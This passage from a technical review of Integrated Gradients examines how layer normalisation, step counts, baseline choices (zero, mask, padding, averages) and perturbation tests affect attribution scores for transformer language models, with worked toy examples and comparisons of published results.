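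and $\alpha$ cancels almost completely as long as $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$. With $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, a copy at 5% of the original size produces 99.8% of the original output, and a copy at 1% still produces 95%. RMSNorm behaves the same way, with $r$ in place of $\sigma$.

IG with a zero baseline feeds the network scaled-down copies of the input embeddings. The normalised vector saturates extremely early along this path, with half of its change complete by $\alpha=0.0018$ and almost none left after the first few hundredths.

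### LibraGrad's proposition

In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) analysed how this affects a finite sum. Their Proposition 5 covers IG with a zero baseline and a fixed number $n$ of equally spaced steps, applied to a single layer normalisation without the learned scale and shift. For each output component, the sum of the input coordinates' computed scores tends to zero as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero.

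To prove this, differentiate the scaled output with respect to $\alpha$:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\mathrm{LN}(\alpha x)_i=(x_i-\mu)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{(\alpha^2\sigma^2+\varepsilon)^{3/2}} .$$

By the chain rule, this is the gradient of output $i$ at the point $\alpha x$, multiplied by $x$ and added up over the coordinates. The computed total is therefore the average of this expression over the sampled points $\alpha=k/n$:

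$$S_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n (x_i-\mu)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\big((k/n)^2\sigma^2+\varepsilon\big)^{3/2}} .$$

If $\sigma$ is positive, each denominator tends to the positive number $(k\sigma/n)^3$ while each numerator tends to zero. The sum has only $n$ terms, so $S_i$ also tends to zero. The true change, $\mathrm{LN}(x)_i-\mathrm{LN}(0)_i$, tends to $(x_i-\mu)/\sigma$, which is generally not zero. The published proof contains two errors in constant factors, but they do not affect the limit.

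The proposition holds the number of steps fixed and lets $\varepsilon$ shrink. In a real network $\varepsilon$ is fixed, and the sum converges to the correct value if the user takes enough steps. Mehri and colleagues call the instability theoretically unavoidable for a fixed-step approximation, which is true as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero but does not establish how many steps a given model needs.

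They also measured the problem in seven large vision transformers, which classify images by treating patches as tokens. They compared the sum of the scores with the logit of the predicted class on 100 images, using 50 steps and a zero baseline. IG's error averaged 6.2 logits, ranging from 4.0 to 8.5 across the models. Multiplying the input by a single gradient, which isn't guaranteed to be complete in these networks, gave an average error of 8.3. Because the errors are in logits, they don't measure what share of the output change is missing. But IG is complete in theory, so its error should be near zero with enough steps, and 50 were clearly too few.

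Their remedy is to treat the denominator $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$ as a constant when computing gradients, with similar changes to attention and other multiplicative parts of the network. Scores from a single gradient evaluation, including scores for the network's bias terms, then add up to the output exactly. But the modified gradients are no longer gradients of the network's function. In a real normalisation layer, a large value in one coordinate shrinks all the others, and a constant denominator leaves that effect out. The scores also depend on how the network computes its function, so implementation invariance no longer holds.

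### One RMSNorm component, step by step

A single component shows how the number of steps and the size of the vector interact. Suppose one entry of a vector is equal to the vector's root-mean-square size $r$. Along a path from zero, RMSNorm turns it into

$$g(\alpha)=\frac{\alpha r}{\sqrt{\alpha^2r^2+\varepsilon}},\qquad g'(\alpha)=\frac{r\varepsilon}{(\alpha^2r^2+\varepsilon)^{3/2}} .$$

Anyone can reproduce the percentages below by averaging $g'$ over the points $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$ and dividing by the true change $g(1)-g(0)$, with $\varepsilon = 0.00001$. They do not come from the literature.

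| Number of steps $n$ | Share of the change recovered, $r=1$ | Share of the change recovered, $r=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 84% |
| 50 | 2.9% | 94% |
| 100 | 11% | 97% |
| 300 | 49% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 99.7% |

With $r=1$ and 20 steps, the first sample lies at $\alpha=0.05$, where $g$ has already made 99.8% of its rise. Even 300 steps, the upper end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient for their networks, recover only half of the change. Reducing the gap to 5% takes about 3,200 steps, or roughly $10\,r/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in general, so the number depends on the size of the embeddings as much as on the architecture. Developers often initialise embedding tables with values of around 0.02, but training can change the size of the embeddings considerably.

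The placement of the samples matters more than their number. If the sum uses the left end of each interval instead of the right, it includes the point $\alpha=0$, where the slope is 316. With $r=1$ and 20 steps, the computed change is then about 16 times the true one. Placing the samples at $\alpha=(k/20)^4$ and weighting each by the speed of the path at that point recovers 100.0% of the true change with the same 20 evaluations. Changing the speed along a path does not affect the exact scores, so this only reduces the integration error.

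An accurate sum is still taken along the same path. For $r=1$, 95% of the computed change now comes from vectors less than a hundredth the size of the actual embedding. These points are unsupported, and more accurate integration gives them their full weight in the explanation.

Scores for individual dimensions can hide the part of the output change that numerical integration misses. For the vector (1, 1), where $r=1$, the exact IG scores of the two coordinates for the first output of RMSNorm are 3.72 and −2.72, which sum to the true change of 1. With 20 right-endpoint steps, the scores are 1.80 and −1.80, and their sum, the token score, is only about 0.005. The score vector is still long, so ranking tokens by its length would not reveal the error.

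### Why a whole transformer is not scale-invariant

If a transformer consisted only of normalisation layers, shrinking its input would hardly matter. But it also has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In most recent language models, a layer normalises a copy of the current vector $h$, computes something from that copy and adds the result to the original:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+\text{layer}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h)\big).$$

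In the first layer, $h$ is the embedding $\alpha e$. Its normalised copy and the layer's output barely change along most of the path, while the part of $h$ that bypasses the layer scales with $\alpha$. The next normalisation therefore receives a mixture whose proportions change, and its output changes gradually. The gradients do not vanish, but a coarse sum captures only some of a word's effects. It gives the word almost no credit for what the first layer computes from the normalised embedding, because that contribution changes when $\alpha$ is too close to zero.

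The integration error can differ greatly between outputs, as a small constructed example shows. A token has the embedding (1, 0), and the first layer writes $u=\alpha/\sqrt{\alpha^2+2\varepsilon}$ into the second coordinate, a value it can compute from the RMSNorm of the embedding scaled by $\alpha$. The residual connection then passes the vector $(\alpha,u)$ to a second RMSNorm, whose outputs are both 0 at the baseline and close to 1 at the actual input. A 20-step sum gives 0.98 for the first output, which is nearly correct, but −0.43 for the second, which has the wrong sign. The second output jumps from 0 to about 1.41 before the first sample and then falls slowly to 1, so the sum captures only the fall.

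Position embeddings can also prevent the steep start. Some models, such as BERT and GPT-2, add a position vector $p$ to each word embedding $e$. If the user scales only the word embedding, the first normalisation receives $p+\alpha e$. This vector turns gradually from the direction of $p$ towards that of $p+e$ and does not approach zero unless $p$ is small or points almost opposite to $e$. If the user scales the sum, the path starts at zero and the steep start returns. Models that encode position inside the attention computation, such as the LLaMA family, have no position vector to keep the input away from zero.

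The scores can also depend on whether the path runs before or after the first normalisation. Suppose the first operation is an RMSNorm with no residual connection around it, and the embedding has size $r=1$. If the user scales the embedding before this step, the later layers receive nearly the same vector at all 20 sampled points. If the user scales the normalised vector instead, the later layers receive it at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to full size. These are different paths through the later layers, so they can give different scores even when both integrals are exact.

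This choice is easy to make by accident. In BERT, the embedding module adds the word and position vectors and then applies layer normalisation. Attaching Layer Integrated Gradients to the whole module places the path after the normalisation, while attaching it to the word table inside the module places the path before it. Starting after the normalisation does not remove the difficulty entirely, because later normalisation layers can also cancel the effect of shrinking all their inputs by the same factor. A nonzero baseline usually keeps the path away from the steep region, but the scores then describe a different comparison.

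### Large gradients and attention sinks

*Jacobian Scopes* traces the gradients along a path from a zero baseline in LLaMA-3.2. Near the baseline, the gradients are large and concentrate on the earliest tokens, which the paper links to attention sinks.

Attention is the step in which a transformer moves information between tokens. Each position takes a weighted average of information from the positions visible to it, with weights that sum to one. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of this weight even though its content has little bearing on the prediction. A common explanation is that the weight must be assigned to some token even when none is relevant, and the first token is visible from every later position.

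Normalisation alone could explain why the gradients are large. A small sideways movement turns a short vector much more than a long one, so the output of RMSNorm is more sensitive to such movements when its input is short. For $r=1$, this sensitivity is about 20 times as high at $\alpha=0.05$ as at the actual input, and for $r=0.02$ it is about 6 times as high. But this effect would raise the gradients of all tokens of similar size, so the concentration on early tokens needs another cause. Attention sinks are a plausible one.

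However, the trace does not show that the unsupported part of the path creates the effect. *Jacobian Scopes* also reports elevated scores for early tokens from one of its own methods, which takes a single gradient at the actual input, and attributes these to attention sinks too. Integrating from zero may amplify a distortion already present at real inputs. A trace from a different baseline would help determine whether the unsupported part of the path creates the distortion or amplifies it.

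The paper suggests that these distortions contributed to IG's weaker results in its removal tests. Those tests used 20 steps at $\alpha=0.05, 0.10,\dots,1$, the same grid as in the RMSNorm example, so integration error may also have contributed. Repeating them with several hundred steps, or with more samples near zero, would show how much of the weakness is due to IG itself.

### A bound on the integration error

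Niwarthana and colleagues give a standard bound for a straight segment with displacement $\Delta$. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. With $m$ right-endpoint steps, the error in the total is at most

$$\frac{L\,\|\Delta\|^2}{2m} .$$

The slope of the output along the segment changes at a rate of at most $L\|\Delta\|^2$. Using the slope at the right end of an interval of width $1/m$ therefore causes an error of at most $L\|\Delta\|^2/(2m^2)$, so the total error over $m$ intervals is at most $L\|\Delta\|^2/(2m)$. Doubling the number of steps halves this bound, and doubling the length of the segment quadruples it if $L$ stays the same.

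For the RMSNorm component with $r=1$, $L\|\Delta\|^2$ is at least 86,000. With 20 steps the bound is then about 2,100, although the actual error is just under 1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 would take about 860,000 steps, but 3,200 are enough in practice. The bound is correct but far too loose to choose a step count for such a layer, and $L$ is generally unknown for a full network.

The bound does not depend on whether the points are supported, so a path through real genotypes has no automatic numerical advantage, as Niwarthana and colleagues acknowledge. However, they measured smoother gradients on their path in the Parkinson's model. The average gradient length was 1.12, compared with 2.81 on the straight line, and the variance from step to step was 0.09, compared with 0.87.

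Despite this large difference in variance, the completeness gaps were similar. With $m=10$, the normalised gap was 0.052 for the straight line and 0.041 for the path through real genotypes, and with $m=50$ it fell to 0.011 and 0.008. These roughly fivefold drops match an error proportional to $1/m$. The genotype path's slightly smaller gap may also come from extra computation, because its published algorithm takes $m$ steps on each segment and the paths average 4.1 segments. At $m=10$, it therefore uses about 41 gradient evaluations to reach a gap of 0.041, while the straight line reaches 0.011 with 50.

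### Measuring the completeness gap

Since no general step count is safe, the user has to check the result for the model at hand. The usual measure expresses the completeness gap as a share of the change in output:

$$\text{relative gap}=\frac{\left|\sum_t A_t-\big(F(x)-F(x')\big)\right|}{\left|F(x)-F(x')\right|} .$$

The two extra model evaluations, at $x$ and $x'$, take little compute compared with the integration. They must use the same output as the gradients, such as the same class logit, and anything held fixed along the path must have the same value at the baseline. If the change in output is close to zero, the ratio becomes unstable and the absolute gap is more informative. An average over many inputs can hide individual failures, so the spread of the gaps matters too.

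In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on a weather-forecasting network. Their baseline was the average climate, and the inputs were continuous quantities such as temperature. For the 50 forecasts with the largest errors, chosen with a cap on each type of variable, four steps recovered a median of 96% of the output change. Some individual gaps exceeded 5%, so they recommend eight steps if a graphics processor is available. For two predictions during Hurricane Laura, four steps recovered 99.42% and 98.8% of the change, and 64 steps recovered 99.99%. The ranking of the most important inputs was almost identical with four steps and with 64.

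By contrast, 50 steps left large errors in the vision transformers, so a step count that works for one model and baseline is a poor guide to what another needs. The weather study's procedure applies directly to learned embeddings, although the study did not involve them.

Lucatelli and colleagues also computed the Pearson correlation between the scores from $m$ steps and those from $2m$ steps. This can reveal errors in individual scores that don't show up in the total, but correlation ignores a common scale factor. In the RMSNorm example with $r=1$, 20 steps recover 0.5% of the change and 40 steps recover 1.9%. If all the token scores within each run were too small by the same factor, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly even though both miss more than 98% of the change. Also comparing the sizes of the scores would reveal this error.

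The completeness gap can be zero even when individual scores are wrong, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the total. For example, an output might add one normalised component from token A, subtract an identical one from token B and add 1 for token C through a linear term. With $r=1$, the correct scores are 1, −1 and 1, but twenty steps give about 0.005, −0.005 and 1. The gap is zero, although the scores of A and B are too small by a factor of about 200.

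A large gap is therefore a clear warning that the computed values are not the true IG scores, while a small gap is only partial evidence that they are. A small gap also does not show that the path is a good choice, because completeness holds on every path. For example, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that passes credit from a feature to its assumed causes, such as from a gene to the protein that regulates it. The method satisfies completeness, but it can give a non-zero score to a feature that the model does not use at all. Such a score may be useful to a biologist studying the cell, but it does not describe what the model relies on.

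## Sensitivity tests: how much the baseline changes the explanation

The toy model returns the product of two feature values. From a zero baseline, the input (2, 3) receives scores of 3 and 3. Moving the baseline to (1, 1) changes the path to $(1+\alpha,\,1+2\alpha)$ and gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1=1\cdot\int_0^1(1+2\alpha)\,d\alpha=2,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=2\int_0^1(1+\alpha)\,d\alpha=3 .$$

The scores now sum to 5, because the output at the new baseline is 1. The two features were tied, but the second now scores higher, even though the model, input and prediction have not changed. A baseline of (−1, −1) gives scores of 3 and 2, which reverses the ranking.

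For a general baseline $(b_1,b_2)$ the scores are

$$\mathrm{IG}_1=\tfrac12(2-b_1)(3+b_2),\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=\tfrac12(3-b_2)(2+b_1),$$

and their difference is $2b_2-3b_1$. The features tie only if the baseline lies on the line through (0, 0) and the input. These integrals are exact and satisfy completeness, so neither more steps nor a check of the completeness gap would reveal which ranking to trust.

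### Compared with what?

IG divides the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, so every score depends on the baseline the user chooses. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores divide the change from having neither feature to having both. With a baseline of (2, 0), the first feature is already present, so the second receives all 6. Both explanations are correct, but they answer different questions. Similarly, a doctor who asks why a patient's predicted risk is high may mean high compared with a healthy person or with the same patient last year.

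With embeddings, the comparison with the baseline can be unclear. At the baseline (1, 1), each feature is neither present nor absent, so the scores of 2 and 3 measure a change from a state that nobody can interpret.

How much a new baseline can change a ranking depends on the model. Suppose a sentiment model adds up a value $g(e)$ for each word, regardless of its position, and the user places the same baseline vector $b$ at every position. Each word then scores $g(e)-g(b)$, so a new baseline shifts all scores by the same amount and preserves their order. If "superb" has a value of 2, "film" 0 and "dull" −1.5, a baseline with value 0 gives those same scores, while a baseline with value 1 gives 1, −1 and −2.5. The neutral word "film" now appears to count against the review, and "dull" ranks above "superb" by absolute size. If a new baseline also changes the order of the signed scores, the model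 must be using interactions or word positions.

### The dispute over the zero vector

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector for text, although they concede that it is not a valid input. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embedding vectors, which makes the zero vector the limiting case of an unimportant word. They do not report vector lengths, but the mechanism is plausible for one of the networks they explained, a convolutional question classifier. Its first step computes weighted sums of embedding values, so a short vector adds little to the sums and a zero vector adds nothing.

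In transformers, layer normalisation weakens this argument because it can give a word with a short embedding as much influence as one with a long embedding. It also causes the numerical failure near zero.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, object that replacing an input with zero assumes the zero vector "bears no information". Their method learns the replacement vector and looks for tokens it can replace without changing the prediction. Training adjusts the vector so that the method can replace as many tokens as possible while keeping the output within a set margin.

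A learned vector doesn't depend on where training placed the origin, but a vector that preserves predictions doesn't necessarily represent absence. If nine in ten examples were positive, a vector that pushed predictions toward "positive" could allow more replacements than a neutral one. Using it as an IG baseline would hide some of the evidence for positive predictions.

Enguehard (2023) also cautions in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that a vector of zeros may lie close to a word with a specific meaning, in which case the path would start from something like that word. None of these objections shows that a zero baseline gives worse scores in practice, but together they remove most of the original reason for preferring it in a transformer.

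### Padding, unknown and mask tokens

Padding tokens fill up short texts so that a model can process texts of different lengths together. Attention normally skips padded positions, so the model rarely processes the padding vector as content, even though it seems to stand for "no word here". A baseline of padding vectors that attention doesn't skip is therefore unlike the model's usual inputs. Skipping them only at the baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the output would jump as soon as attention included them, and completeness requires the output to change without jumps.

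Enguehard describes the padding vector as untrained and writes it as a row of zeros, but Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suspect that training may have changed it. Whether training changes the vector can differ between models, and a user can check by comparing the vector with its starting value or with zero.

The unknown token stands for a word outside the vocabulary. It appeared often in the training of models with whole-word vocabularies, mainly in place of names and rare words, so its vector may represent "something rare". Models that split words into fragments seldom use it, so its vector may have hardly changed from its random starting value.

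The mask token is more likely to be a familiar input, because BERT was trained to predict words hidden behind it. Enguehard argues that, because a mask can replace any word, its vector should ideally be equally close to every word. Sinha Roy and Kundu likewise call it equally unbiased towards all words. Neither paper reports the distances, and equal distance would not ensure a neutral output. For example, the point (0, 5) is equally far from words at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but a model that adds the two coordinates returns 5 at that point and 1 and −1 at the words.

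BERT's training also replaces only about one token in eight with a mask, so a text made entirely of masks is unfamiliar to the model even though the mask token itself is familiar. Fine-tuning, for sentiment classification for example, usually involves no masks at all. And a mask represents a hidden word, not the absence of a word.

### Averages and sampled real inputs

The average embedding represents the centre of the vocabulary, but no token has this vector. An unweighted average also gives a rare word fragment as much weight as "the".

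The model's output at the average embedding can also differ greatly from its average output. Suppose half of the toy model's inputs contain both features and half contain neither. The average embedding is then (1, 1.5). The model returns 1.5 there, but its average output is 3.

Expected gradients avoid choosing one artificial point. As Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, describe it, the method averages IG over baselines drawn from the training data. If $\mathrm{IG}_i(x;x')$ is the score from baseline $x'$, then

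$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x;x')\big],\qquad \sum_i\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=F(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[F(x')\big].$$

Applying completeness to each baseline and averaging gives the second equation. The scores therefore explain the difference between this output and the average output over the sampled inputs.

The average scores depend on how common each feature is. Suppose the first toy feature appears in three quarters of inputs and the second, independently, in half. The four possible baselines are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3), with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 3/8. They give score pairs of (3, 3), (0, 6), (6, 0) and (0, 0), respectively. Weighted by these probabilities, the average scores are 1.125 for the first feature and 2.625 for the second. They sum to 3.75, which is the output of 6 minus the average baseline output of 2.25. The more common feature gets a lower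 score because the baseline often contains it already.

For text, expected gradients start every path at a real sentence, but the points between the two ends are still blends of two sentences. The pairing of words is also arbitrary, because the third word of one sentence has no natural counterpart in a sentence of a different length. If most sampled baselines are positive reviews, the model's output for another positive review differs little from its output for them, which leaves little to explain. The integral is an average over positions on the path, so users can estimate the scores with a single gradient per sampled baseline, taken at a random position. If they run a full integration for each baseline instead, they can use the spread between runs for error bars.

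Kamalov and colleagues propose a variant that samples baselines along the line between a fixed baseline and the input. They prove that this variant equals a single integral that gives more weight to gradients closer to the input. With uniform sampling, the weight is $\alpha$, and the scores in the toy example become 2 and 2.

Under the paper's model of random gradient noise, sampling baselines reduces the variance of each score to a third. But for a linear function it also halves the scores, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the score. The paper's experiments use three simple functions with artificial noise. In embedding space, the sampled baselines would themselves be unsupported points, so the method doesn't solve the original problem.

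### Should the output at the baseline be near zero?

Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the output at the baseline is near zero. The scores then add up to almost the whole output, so a reader can interpret them without thinking about the baseline.

The rule does not determine the explanation. Every baseline $(0,b)$ in the toy model has an output of exactly zero, but the scores, $3+b$ and $3-b$, vary with $b$. Varying $b$ from −3 to 3 produces every split of 6 into two non-negative parts.

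Sundararajan and colleagues require a baseline to convey a complete absence of signal as well as give a zero output. They give the example of a microscope image altered slightly to score zero for "elephant", which could introduce artefacts into the explanation if used as a baseline. For embeddings, this requirement leads back to the original problem of deciding what conveys an absence of signal.

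The meaning of "near zero" also depends on the output. With a thousand classes, a probability near zero usually reflects a lack of particular evidence for that class. If the only classes are "positive" and "negative" sentiment, a near-zero probability of "positive" means the probability of "negative" is near one, and a neutral text would score about 0.5. A single logit has no natural zero in a model that converts logits to probabilities with a softmax, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

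Sinha Roy and Kundu applied the rule to the mask and padding tokens at five text lengths.

| Output at the baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

They prefer the mask because its output is almost zero for longer texts, but they do not identify the model or the type of output behind these numbers. The numbers cannot be probabilities, because some are above 1. If they are log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities), 0.07 corresponds to a probability of 52% and 1.12 to 75%, so at 100 tokens the mask is close to neutral but padding is not. If the numbers are single logits, their distance from zero means little.

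The mask also fails the test for short texts. With one mask token, the model's output is nearly the same as with padding, and with ten it is still 0.48. A row of masks contains no words, so the model must be responding to the number of tokens, and we can't assume that any fixed token is neutral at every length.

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) accept a non-zero output for the baseline. They work with image detectors, which return bounding boxes and class scores even for an entirely black image. Finding an input that makes all of these outputs zero is close to impossible, so they fix the baseline input and use the model's output for it as the reference. The same approach applies to embeddings. A user who reports the model's outputs for both the baseline and the input being explained shows the reader exactly which difference the attribution scores explain,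 although this does not justify the choice of baseline.

### What changes when researchers swap the baseline

Enguehard ran IG with the mask token and the padding token as baselines on three language models, each fine-tuned on three sets of sentiment data. One test measured comprehensiveness, the change in the prediction after removing the 20% of words the method ranks highest, where a larger change is better. Enguehard also tested Sanyal and Ren's Discretized IG, which replaces the straight path with one that passes close to real word embeddings.

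| Data | Model | IG, padding | IG, mask | Discretized IG, padding | Discretized IG, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| SST2 | RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.249 | 0.263 |
| SST2 | BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 0.186 | 0.534 | 0.297 | 0.304 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.169 | 0.441 | 0.187 | 0.186 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.192 | 0.207 |
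| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.341 | 0.257 | 0.273 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 0.151 | 0.354 | 0.153 | 0.223 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.201 | 0.307 | 0.267 | 0.293 |

Changing the baseline from padding to the mask raises the result for IG in all nine cases, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9. In every row, Discretized IG does better than ordinary IG with the padding baseline but worse with the mask. A researcher who tested only one baseline would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which path does better with the other.

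Multiplying the input by its gradient serves as a control in these tests because it uses no baseline. Its comprehensiveness hardly differs between the two sets of runs, and for DistilBERT on SST2 it is 0.112 in both. Its score on a second test, based on log-odds, moves from −0.263 to −0.454 for BERT on SST2, even though the explanation should be the same. The log-odds test itself probably changed with the baseline token, so comprehensiveness is the safer comparison.

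Enguehard's own method, Sequential IG, depends less on the baseline. It varies one word at a time, so it never gives the model a text made entirely of masks or padding. On SST2 with DistilBERT, comprehensiveness is 0.473 with a mask baseline and 0.466 with a padding baseline. The largest difference is for RoBERTa on IMDB, where comprehensiveness falls from 0.404 with the mask to 0.291 with padding.

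The choice of baseline also complicates Sinha Roy and Kundu's claim that their new path outperforms IG. They use the mask as the baseline for their method. Their comprehensiveness for IG on SST2 with DistilBERT is 0.248, almost the same as Enguehard's result from padding, which suggests they ran IG from padding. Their method reaches 0.389, but Enguehard gets 0.445 with IG from the mask. Some or all of the gain they attribute to the path may therefore come from the baseline.

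*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* reaches a less favourable conclusion about the mask baseline. It compares zero, mask, padding and average baselines on BERTAgent, a RoBERTa-based model that scores how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action. The comparison uses 4,735 tweets and sentences from four collections, with 300 integration steps. The study measures how much the output changes when the highest-ranked words are removed and, separately, when only those words are kept.

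The baselines differ only slightly in the removal tests, but the mask is consistently the worst, a difference the study describes as statistically significant. Zero, padding and the average perform about equally well. The mask has the smallest integration error, however, with zero close behind. The study chooses the zero baseline, partly because the model's output for it is closest to zero for most text lengths. This criterion has a clear meaning in BERTAgent, where positive and negative scores express opposite tendencies.

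Too few steps are unlikely to explain why the two studies disagree about the mask. The BERTAgent study found almost identical removal results for any number of steps from 50 upwards, with every baseline, and Enguehard used 50. The disagreement may instead come from the different tasks and outputs, or from the BERTAgent study's ranking of words by absolute score. As the "superb" and "dull" example shows, a baseline that is not neutral can change that ranking even when the signed order stays the same. Neither study isolates the cause, but together they show that a baseline recommended for one fine-tuned model may fail for another, even when both derive from RoBERTa.

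### A baseline built into training

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes the strongest case for the mask baseline, with a model called Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. Its training masks each block of text at its own random rate between 0 and 1, so the blocks range from almost intact to almost entirely masked. A fully masked starting point is therefore much closer to Steerling-8B's training data than to BERT's.

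The paper argues that autoregressive models, which predict each token from those before it, have no such baseline. The recommendations for these models are weaker. Enguehard resorts to padding for models such as GPT-2, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest either zero or padding. GPT-2 does not come with a padding token, so users often substitute the end-of-text token, which has its own meaning.

The argument about training is sound for the starting point. But the paper also describes the route to the actual word as "a path of states the model was trained on", which is incorrect because the model was not trained on the points between a mask and a word.

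A trained baseline also does not make the scores match the paper's definition of a token's importance, which is the drop in the output logit when a mask replaces that token. If IG moves all tokens together, its scores can differ from these drops. In the toy model, for example, both features score 3, although removing either one lowers the output by 6. The paper's formula follows a single token and does not specify whether the others move with it. If they stay fixed, the exact score equals the drop, so the integration is unnecessary.

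The paper's four interpretability metrics concern internal concepts, so none tests whether a mask baseline makes token scores more faithful, or whether autoregressive models do worse without one. The claim rests on reasoning about the training procedure, not on an experiment. The same project trained autoregressive and diffusion models across a range of sizes, so a direct comparison would be possible. The paper also credits earlier work with adding masked inputs during fine-tuning, so an autoregressive model might acquire a similar baseline after its main training.

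### Baselines for health records

Health-record models complicate the comparison because each entry contains a time as well as a diagnosis code. Many transformers represent an entry by adding an embedding for the diagnosis to another for the date or the patient's age. A user can set only the diagnosis embeddings to zero and leave the time embeddings in place. The scores are then relative to an imaginary patient with the same number of entries at the same times but no recorded diagnoses.

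This choice gives time a score of zero, even if the model relies on it. If the first toy feature stands for a diagnosis and the second for its timing, the risk is their product. With a baseline of (0, 3), the diagnosis receives 6 and the timing 0, whereas with (0, 0) each receives 3. Frequent visits can themselves signal illness, but when the times are fixed, their effect is part of the output at the baseline, so the diagnosis scores alone don't show how much of the risk came from the pattern of visits.

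Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar choice for translation, setting all word embeddings to zero except those of the start and end markers. Fixing the markers loses little because they appear in every sentence, but the timing of visits varies between patients and may be what a clinician wants to know about.

How the model combines codes determines whether a zero vector can represent a missing diagnosis. Some models sum the embeddings of all codes recorded at a visit. An absent code adds nothing to that sum, so the zero vector corresponds exactly to a visit without codes, although the training data may contain no such visits. Other models give each recorded code its own position, so an absent code has none. A zero vector in one of those positions represents a blank entry, which a real record would not contain.

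Software defaults can lead to unintended comparisons. If a user specifies no baseline for Layer Integrated Gradients, the Captum library replaces every entry number with 0 and looks up the embedding for entry 0. Depending on the vocabulary, that entry may be padding, a start marker or an ordinary diagnosis. If it is a diagnosis, the explanation compares the patient with someone who has that diagnosis at every position in the record.

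## Perturbation tests: what happens when high-scoring inputs are removed

If attribution scores describe what a model relies on, removing the highest-scoring words from a text should change the prediction more than removing other words. Most of the experimental evidence on IG for text comes from tests of this kind, including the comparisons of mask and padding baselines. But the choice of what replaces the removed words can determine which attribution method performs best.

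### What the tests measure

Let $p(\hat y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class $\hat y$ for the text $x$. Write $x_{-k}$ for the text without the top $k$% of words in a method's ranking, and $x_{+k}$ for a text that contains only those words. Three common measures compare the probabilities and average the result over many texts:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x_{-k}),$$

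$$\text{sufficiency}=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x_{+k}),$$

$$\text{log-odds}=\log\frac{p(\hat y\mid x_{-k})}{p(\hat y\mid x)} .$$

Suppose a model gives a review a 90% probability of being positive. The probability falls to 60% when the top-ranked words are removed, and to 85% when only those words are kept. Comprehensiveness is 0.30, sufficiency is 0.05 and the log-odds score is $\log(0.6/0.9)=-0.41$. Higher comprehensiveness, lower sufficiency and a more negative log-odds score are better. The name "log-odds" is misleading because the measure compares probabilities, not odds.

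Sanyal and Ren set $k$ to 20, and later studies of similar models followed them. They print the formula for comprehensiveness with the opposite sign, but their results match the version above.

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) combines several levels of removal. In the version that *Jacobian Scopes* uses, $\Delta_k$ is the change in the log-probability of the correct next token after removal of the top $k$%, and

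$$\text{AOPC}=\sum_i \tfrac12\,(k_{i+1}-k_i)\,(\Delta_{k_i}+\Delta_{k_{i+1}}),\qquad k\in\{5\%,10\%,20\%\}.$$

More negative values are better. The formula gives an area, but the paper describes its results as averages, so the absolute size of a value is hard to interpret, though this does not affect comparisons between methods.

All four measures use only the scores' ranking of the words. Scores of 3 and 2 give the same results as scores of 300 and 2, so these tests cannot show whether a score has the right size.

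Removal tests can also miss words that the model uses. Suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains "superb" or "wonderful", and a review contains both. Removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged, so a test that removes one word gives a method no credit for finding it. Sufficiency gives full credit, because either word alone is enough for the prediction. Film reviews often state their verdict more than once, so the two measures can favour different methods on the same data.

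### What replaces a removed word

A tester can delete a word, which shortens the text and shifts the positions of later words, or keep the position and fill it with a zero vector, a padding token or a mask token. All of these can produce unnatural inputs. This difficulty led Sundararajan and colleagues to argue from axioms instead of experiments. Genotype models allow a more natural replacement, since a variant can take another value that actually occurs.

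The replacement can also favour methods that use it as their baseline. Take the toy model that multiplies two feature values, with the input (2, 3), and let a test replace a removed feature by $b_1$ or $b_2$. Removing the first feature lowers the output from 6 to $3b_1$, and removing the second lowers it to $2b_2$. The first drop exceeds the second by

$$(6-3b_1)-(6-2b_2)=2b_2-3b_1 .$$

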